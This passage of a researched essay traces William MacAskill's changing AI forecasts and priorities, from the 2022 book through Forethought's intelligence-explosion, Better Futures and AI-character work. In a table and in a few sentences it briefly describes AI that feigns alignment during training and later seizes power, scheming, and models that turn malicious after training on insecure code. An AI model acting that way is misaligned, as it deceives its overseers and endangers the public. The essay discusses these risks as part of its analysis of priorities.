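If we accept the 33% anyway, MacAskill and Lifland disagreed more about how dangerous transformative AI would be than about whether it would arrive. Lifland's probability that it would arrive was 80%, about 2.4 times MacAskill's. His probability that it would take over if it did arrive was 44% (35/80), almost five times MacAskill's 9% (3/33).

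Lifland thought stagnation was less likely than MacAskill did. He gave transformative AI 80% and expected stagnation in a quarter of the remaining futures, or 5% overall. MacAskill's figures imply stagnation in about half of the futures without transformative AI. MacAskill's main argument was that research keeps getting harder, because research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has not sped up. Lifland accepted the 500-fold increase but doubted that GDP statistics capture what researchers now produce, especially in software. He also thought that a stagnating country would turn to human cloning or genetic enhancement. Five forecasters, including Lifland, gave stagnation an average probability of 5%, with estimates ranging from 1% to 10%.

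Lifland also complained that readers had to find these numbers in an endnote, and might not learn that many longtermists considered AI by far the most important risk. MacAskill replied in the comments that he was too overloaded to engage fully, but that the post was "an excellent example of constructive critical engagement". He did not defend the 3% or the 35% there. In another comment, which Lifland quotes, MacAskill said he too thought the large majority of existential risk came from AI, which is consistent with the endnote.

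Later that month MacAskill co-authored *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), which gave much higher probabilities. It put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its assumptions. According to a footnote, the probabilities were Beckstead's own and not necessarily the team's, so they are not evidence of what MacAskill believed.

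### Since 2022

In his comment of late 2025, MacAskill put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, depending on how it is defined. Buck Shlegeris had guessed in the same discussion that MacAskill's estimate was 5%. The 3% from 2022 is well inside MacAskill's range, so his estimate of the risk seems to have changed little while he was moving his career to AI.

MacAskill came to expect "massive acceleration" in progress and considered it the key challenge. His best guess was that, once AI fully automates AI research, a single year would bring three to five years of progress at current rates, and he gave a 10–20% chance of a much larger explosion. This differs greatly from expecting automation to continue at its old pace, though it doesn't strictly contradict the 2019 figure, which was about world GDP doubling in six months. If he now thinks transformative AI is very likely and still puts the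 total risk at around 3%, he must have become more optimistic about what happens when it arrives. This inference is speculative because it relies on Lifland's 33% and on one point in a wide range.

He has been vaguer about dates. He singled out the next ten or fifteen years in 2024 and the next five or ten in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, but gave no probability for either period. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he expected AI to take over more and more of the economy until "essentially the whole economy is automated". This expectation is hard to reconcile with a 35% chance of stagnation, but he does not appear to have published a new figure.

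Ord has been more specific, giving a median of 2038 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with about a 10% chance that such AI takes more than a century to arrive. Even Ege Erdil, his example of someone with long timelines, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

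AI has advanced much faster than MacAskill's 2022 figures suggested, though four years cannot settle forecasts that run to 2100. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. That time was about an hour in March 2025, and METR has found that it doubles in a matter of months. In the Forethought essay, Ord notes that the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. This evidence suggests that the book's 30% was too low, but the comparison is indirect, because the 30% was about GDP, METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and forecasts can be wrong. The 2019 prediction that AI would stay narrow has done worse, since the same general-purpose models now write software and prove theorems.

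If so, the 35% for stagnation was probably too high, because it depended on a large chance that transformative AI would not arrive. MacAskill's figures implied that stagnation would happen in about half of the futures without transformative AI. If that share stays the same and the chance of transformative AI is 80%, as Lifland estimated, the chance of stagnation falls to about 10%.

The evidence on the 3% chance of takeover is less clear. If we keep the 9% chance of takeover given transformative AI, but raise the chance that such AI arrives from 33% to 90%, the 3% rises to about 8%. Whether 9% is right depends on how well developers can control their systems, which measurements of AI capabilities don't show.

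## What MacAskill has recommended working on, from the 2022 book to Forethought

*What We Owe the Future* describes two ways to help the long-run future. We can make civilisation last, by preventing extinction or permanent collapse, or make it better while it lasts, mainly by improving the values that guide it. The book covers values first, then extinction, collapse and stagnation. It includes stagnation because a civilisation that stops advancing could get stuck with the technology to make deadly pathogens but not to defend against them. AI matters a great deal in the chapter on lock-in, but elsewhere the book discusses it alongside pandemics, war between great powers, and climate change.

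Since so much is uncertain, MacAskill suggested doing things that look good on many different views, keeping options open, and learning more. Clean energy was a favourite example. It limits warming and air pollution, and it leaves coal in the ground for the survivors of a collapse, who might need it to industrialise again.

### Lock-in, with and without AGI

The book's main evidence that values could have turned out differently is the abolition of slavery. MacAskill argues that economic change did not make abolition inevitable, and that abolition depended heavily on a campaign begun by a small group of Quakers. He compares history to molten glass, which is easy to shape while hot and very hard to change once cooled. In ancient China, for example, many schools of thought competed until the Qin dynasty suppressed most of them. The Han dynasty then adopted Confucianism, which remained the official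 doctrine for most of the next two thousand years.

Even Confucianism eventually lost its hold, because rulers die and foreign ideas get in. AGI could remove those limits on how long one set of values can dominate. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill therefore recommends keeping values open to change for as long as possible, with many different societies, free debate, and no rush into irreversible decisions. He admits that this is slightly paradoxical, because we may have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

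He was already worried about lock-in in 2020, and he did not think it required AGI. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said that a dictator could clone himself a thousand times, give the clones an intense moral education, and choose the most loyal as his successor. A totalitarian state would only have to last until someone invented a technology that made its rule permanent. He also worried that the most fundamentalist religious groups could slowly take over by having the most children. His concern with bad human values therefore came before his turn to AI, though he later revised how soon he expected the technology that could make those values permanent.

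### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought, set out the new agenda in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, unless we agree to slow it down.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the work AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, because companies have about 2.5 times as much hardware to run them on each year and each unit of hardware does about ten times as much. That is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. The difference matters little while AI does only a small share of research. But they think AI will probably match the total human research effort within two decades, and after that total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate.

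They then estimate how much research effort would have to grow to produce a century of progress in a decade. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, research effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade. In the paper's conservative scenario, training runs stop getting bigger once AI matches humans, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still get 2.5 times more efficient each year and the available hardware doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or 5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million times in ten years. (The text later puts the low estimate at ten billion, which doesn't match the paper's own table, but even ten million is far more than 600.) In the aggressive scenario, AI speeds up its own improvement, and research effort grows 100 trillion-fold.

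The weakest step is the allowance for physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that raising the required increase to 10,000-fold covers slow experiments and scarce equipment, but extra thinking can't always replace a missing result. As MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, we might still not know what a good diet is, because the ideal trial would take 70 years. He and Moorhouse reply in the paper that AI could design much better experiments, and that a century's worth of progress on average could come mostly from fields such as mathematics and computer science. That seems right, but it weakens the case for some of the dangers they go on to list, such as a larger nuclear arsenal, which better mathematics would not produce by itself.

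The paper illustrates why the speed matters by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. On that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. People and institutions would not speed up along with the technology, so it would be as if everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

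AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a report from a Berlin advocacy group, quotes MacAskill and Moorhouse on the growth of AI labour as an example of technological determinism. It criticises many leading proponents of AI for treating superintelligence as inevitable. MacAskill does not appear to have replied. The criticism has some force, since MacAskill and Moorhouse do extrapolate from current trends, but their conclusion is explicitly about what happens if nobody slows down. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours that he expects the explosion to be too fast and recommends slowing it, and that he thought economic growth of about 10% a year would be a good pace.

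### Problems that can't wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse list "grand challenges" that they think we can't simply leave for AI to solve later. Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think that only alignment matters, because if we fail at it, we lose control, and if we succeed, aligned AI can solve our other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, if AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in spending much more on searching for drugs by hand.

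| Challenge | An example from the paper | Why we should start early |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI pretends to be aligned during training and seizes power later | It could happen before we have aligned superintelligence |
| Destructive technology | Enough insect-sized armed drones to kill everyone fit in one large hangar | The weapons could come before the defences |
| Concentration of power | A dictator's automated army never refuses an order | A coup could come first, and limits on power are easier to agree now |
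| Value lock-in | AI enforces a treaty forever, even if both sides regret it | Early choices may be irreversible |
| Digital minds | Companies train AI systems that may be conscious to prefer servitude | Early laws and norms may last |
| Space | One country takes most of the resources beyond Earth | Countries may soon agree new rules |
| Competition | Countries that cut corners on safety pull ahead | Agreements take years to negotiate |
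| Public reasoning | AI produces persuasive arguments for any falsehood | The damage could come before the remedies |

The paper also describes sharing the new wealth as a challenge, and it predicts others that nobody has thought of yet. It lists nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences as exceptions that we can mostly leave for later.

One argument for acting early is that nobody knows yet who will win the race to superintelligence. If the United States and China each think they might lose, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having all of them, so they could agree now that the winner will share. Once there is a winner, it has no reason to make that deal, and it may have no reason to keep one it made earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making such promises credible is very challenging, and they hope AI can help.

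Some of their other proposals are more modest. Governments could let civil servants use the best AI models and train them to do so. Researchers could agree in advance on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning research. While companies still need them, those researchers could also form a union that refuses to work for companies that cross certain lines. The paper also suggests that we might slow the explosion by starting it earlier. If we find the easy improvements to algorithms now, fewer will remain for AI to find all at once. This is risky because it also means reaching dangerous capabilities sooner.

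The paper says that AI takeover gets much less attention than it should, and MacAskill never argued that alignment was unimportant. He gave 80,000 Hours three reasons for working on the other problems himself. Early work on AI takeover had turned out to be very influential, so early work on these problems might be too. Hardly anyone was working on them, and the research is messy and wide-ranging, which suits someone with a background in philosophy. These are good reasons for MacAskill to do this work, but the last one doesn't apply to most people, and none of them shows that the neglected problems are larger than alignment.

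### Better futures

MacAskill tried to compare the problems directly in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, some written with Moorhouse. The series treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the chance that we avoid losing nearly everything this century, whether through extinction or something like an AI takeover. Flourishing is how good the future will be if we survive, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve.

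In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill supposes that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which he says is close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. The ratios in the essay's other examples are also correct, at 361 for 95% and 5%, and 9,801 for 99% and 1%.

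But nobody is going to solve either problem completely, so comparing small improvements is more useful. One percentage point of Surviving adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, while one point of Flourishing adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, or eight times as much. Someone who accepts MacAskill's numbers should still work on survival if the same money buys more than eight times as many percentage points of it. We don't know whether it does. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and it is why he says only that the two problems are "in the same ballpark".

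The factor of eight also depends on the 10% estimate for Flourishing. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris in 2020 that the world had about $250 trillion of wealth, and that if everyone agreed to use it well, things could be tens or hundreds of times better. The essays add that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and that society probably won't reach one by default. If we take Toby Ord's even chance of a near-best future to mean that Flourishing is about 50%, and keep Surviving at 80%, a percentage point of Flourishing is worth only 1.6 times as much as a percentage point of Surviving. The case for changing priorities then mostly disappears unless Flourishing is at least as easy to improve as Surviving.

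MacAskill also argues that the risk of a pleasant future falling far short of what was possible gets less attention than the risk of extinction, because almost everyone has a selfish reason to avoid dying in a catastrophe, while few people have a reason to worry about such a shortfall. He adds that a world that only just escapes extinction is probably badly run, so saving it may be worth less than the average future in which humanity survives. A critic could answer that small changes to the quality of the future will fade over thousands of years, whereas extinction is permanent. One of the essays replies that some near-term events, such as a lock-in of values, could also have lasting effects.

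In Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), MacAskill argues against planning an ideal society, because past utopias look appalling to us now and ours would probably look appalling to our descendants. But he also thinks that solving problems one at a time won't work, because an intelligence explosion would bring too many at once. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can find its own way to a near-best future. It would have very little risk of catastrophe, plenty of wealth, and a wide range of options still open, and better arguments would tend to win. This is close to the 2022 book's advice to keep society open to change.

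The idea does not yet settle hard choices, such as whether to speed AI up to cure disease or slow it down for safety. MacAskill complains that piecemeal problem-solving can't settle that choice, but his own list, which he describes as provisional, includes both abundance and safety, and he doesn't say how to trade them off.

### What effective altruists should do

In 2020 MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that it would be very bad for effective altruism to base everything on AGI arriving soon. He wanted the movement to plan for centuries and support a range of causes. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) argued that a good transition to a world with AGI should be one of the movement's main goals.

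He suggested, as rough targets, that at least 30% of what effective altruist groups teach and about half of the movement's online debate should cover topics beyond its usual ones. He also suggested that about 15% of its members, rising to 30% or more, should work mainly on causes other than AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health. The new causes include the rights of AI systems, AI-assisted coups and the governance of space. He thought that people who moved into these areas would generally do more good than additional people working on technical AI safety.

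This is only a partial reversal. He still wanted work on global health and animals to continue, and he thought there was a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass humans within ten years. He said his own focus on AI was for the next five years. But most of the new causes would be much less urgent if AGI were a century away, so his advice now depends on short timelines far more than it did in 2020. He also changed his view of growing the movement. In 2020 he counted recruiting as an investment that could produce benefits much later. By 2025 he thought there might be too little time for that, and that improving how the movement uses its people and money mattered more.

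One objection is that almost nothing else matters if AI takeover is very likely. MacAskill accepted that his main arguments would look weak to someone who thought takeover that likely. He replied that he had spoken to people with much higher estimates of the risk who still agreed, to varying degrees, that the other problems were important. This is thin support, because he didn't name them or give their reasons. He also raised a more practical problem, that there were few organisations in these areas to join. He expected most people to do something else for now and switch later.

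### AI character

By 2026 one of those causes had become a priority for him. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argued for working on how honest, obedient or altruistic AI systems should be. In the version Forethought published, *AI character is a big deal*, they called this work "among the most valuable things that people can do today". MacAskill and Moorhouse published *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness* in March, a few days after *The importance of AI character* appeared.

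In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared shaping how AI systems behave to choosing a personality for the world's entire workforce. AI systems will advise heads of state, run armies and help design their own successors, and a few people in a few companies currently decide how they will behave. A system that refuses to help with a coup, for instance, makes the coup harder even if the plotters own the system. This work therefore gives people a way to act now on the fear of lock-in that MacAskill described in the 2022 book.

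MacAskill wants AI to be more than an obedient tool and to have some mild "prosocial drives". It might help a user think through a moral dilemma, for example, but it should not push a particular moral theory. Wiblin objected that an AI with no goals of its own might be the safest kind, because it would have no reason to seek power. MacAskill called this a great argument and added in its support that if developers have given a system no goals, any scheming is a clear sign that something has gone wrong.

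But he also saw reasons to doubt it. AI systems learn from text written by people, who have goals, so a system given none might pick some up by accident, and these could be worse than the ones its developers would have chosen. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also became malicious in unrelated ways, apparently because those traits go together in the training data. MacAskill worried that an AI trained to obey any order might similarly take on the character of a person who would do so, such as a psychopath. He said several times that the question was empirical. Experiments on current models can at least begin to answer it, which makes it more tractable than most of the agenda.

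### Spending during an intelligence explosion

In the October 2026 Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, MacAskill returned to the question of whether to give now or later. He and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed why spending money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion could be valuable. They also argued that wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving to other people.

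MacAskill's 2019 case for waiting relied on compound interest, which would have little time to build up if an intelligence explosion came within ten years. But in his 2025 essay for effective altruists, he suggests two other reasons to hold on to some money. If transformative AI arrives within ten years, shares in AI companies could become worth ten times as much or more. And once AI can do a job, a charity can buy as much of that work as it can afford, without having to find and hire people.

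The second effect could be very large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. If that continued, a donor who waited two years could buy 100 times as much AI work of the same quality. But everyone else, including people trying to seize power, could buy it at the same price, so the donor's relative influence would grow much less. Waiting also makes no sense for problems that arrive early. If someone could use AI to take over a government before AI is good enough at research to help prevent it, the money for prevention has to be spent before that help is available.
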